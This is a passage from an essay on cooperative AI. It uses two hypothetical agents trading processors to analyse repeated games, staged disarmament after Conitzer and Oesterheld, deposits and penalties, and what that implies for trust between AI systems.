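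A more patient deceiver would cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth trade. The prime-seeker would then end with 1.7, better than the −1 it would get if betrayed in a single trade. But if both agents know that the tenth trade is the last, both have a reason to defect in it. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

The agents can avoid this if they don't know which trade will be the last. Suppose each trade is followed by another with probability *r*. An agent that expects cooperation to continue can get a total of 0.2/(1 − *r*) on average by cooperating. If it defects, it gets 0.3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if *r* is one third or more. The sea and the processors are limited, though, so the agents would have to make the trades smaller and smaller or find other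 things to exchange.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn that repetition can be a fragile basis for cooperation. In their model of players on a social network, a small change in conditions can take the group from full cooperation to none. They also point out that a nuclear war is fought only once, so repetition cannot support cooperation there.

For cases where some doubt remains, Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss disarmament, a staged exchange that takes place before the game. The players take turns giving up some of their options, and each checks that the other has done so before taking the next step. Each continues because this leads the other to continue. The steps must be planned so that neither player ever gains by stopping. A good sequence doesn't always exist, and finding out whether one does can take impractically long in large games. But if players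 can also give up the option of choosing at random, a sequence that leads to cooperation always exists. Conitzer and Oesterheld think disarmament would suit AI, because two systems could take turns committing to lines of code that rule out certain choices.

Disarmament requires each side to verify what the other has given up, which is difficult with machines. Proceeding in stages protects an agent only if the early steps don't make the other side much stronger. If a tenth of the processors would let the prime-seeker seize the rest, the coral-grower could lose everything in the first trade.

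### Deposits and penalties

The agents could also add a penalty for betrayal. As with the readable representatives, each could leave a deposit with a third party and lose the deposit if it keeps its property. If the deposit is worth more than 1 to its owner, handing over the property is the better choice whatever the other agent does, so neither has to predict the other.

The prime-seeker still has to know that the coral-grower values its deposit. The coral-grower would defect anyway if it had a secret copy of the deposit, or a hidden use for the processors worth far more to it than the deposit. The third party could give the forfeited deposit to the prime-seeker as compensation, but a coral nursery might be worth nothing to an agent that wants primes.

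The third party also has to judge correctly who has cheated. If it punishes 90% of defectors but also 10% of cooperators, defecting raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 80 percentage points, so the deposit has to be worth more than 1.25. If it punishes defectors and cooperators equally often, no deposit is large enough.

Agents can threaten each other with retaliation without involving a third party. Two hostile governments that meet to exchange prisoners could each bring armed guards and warn that the guards will shoot if the other side cheats. But retaliation can harm the agent that carries it out, so the other side may not believe the threat.

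There is slight evidence that such arrangements work better than repetition for present AI models. Kundu and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study of language models, in which contracts produced the most cooperation, followed by mediation, reputation and repetition. Similarity scores ranked from level with contracts to just above repetition, depending on how Kundu and colleagues calculated them. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

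Deposits, penalties and staged exchanges change the game, so they don't show what the coral-grower would do in the original one. With a deposit of 2, a conditional cooperator and a deceiver will both hand over the processors, so the prime-seeker has no reason to revise *p* afterwards. If the coral-grower later proposes a single trade without a deposit, the prime-seeker will again need *p* to be at least one third, or higher if the coral-grower might misread the prime-seeker.
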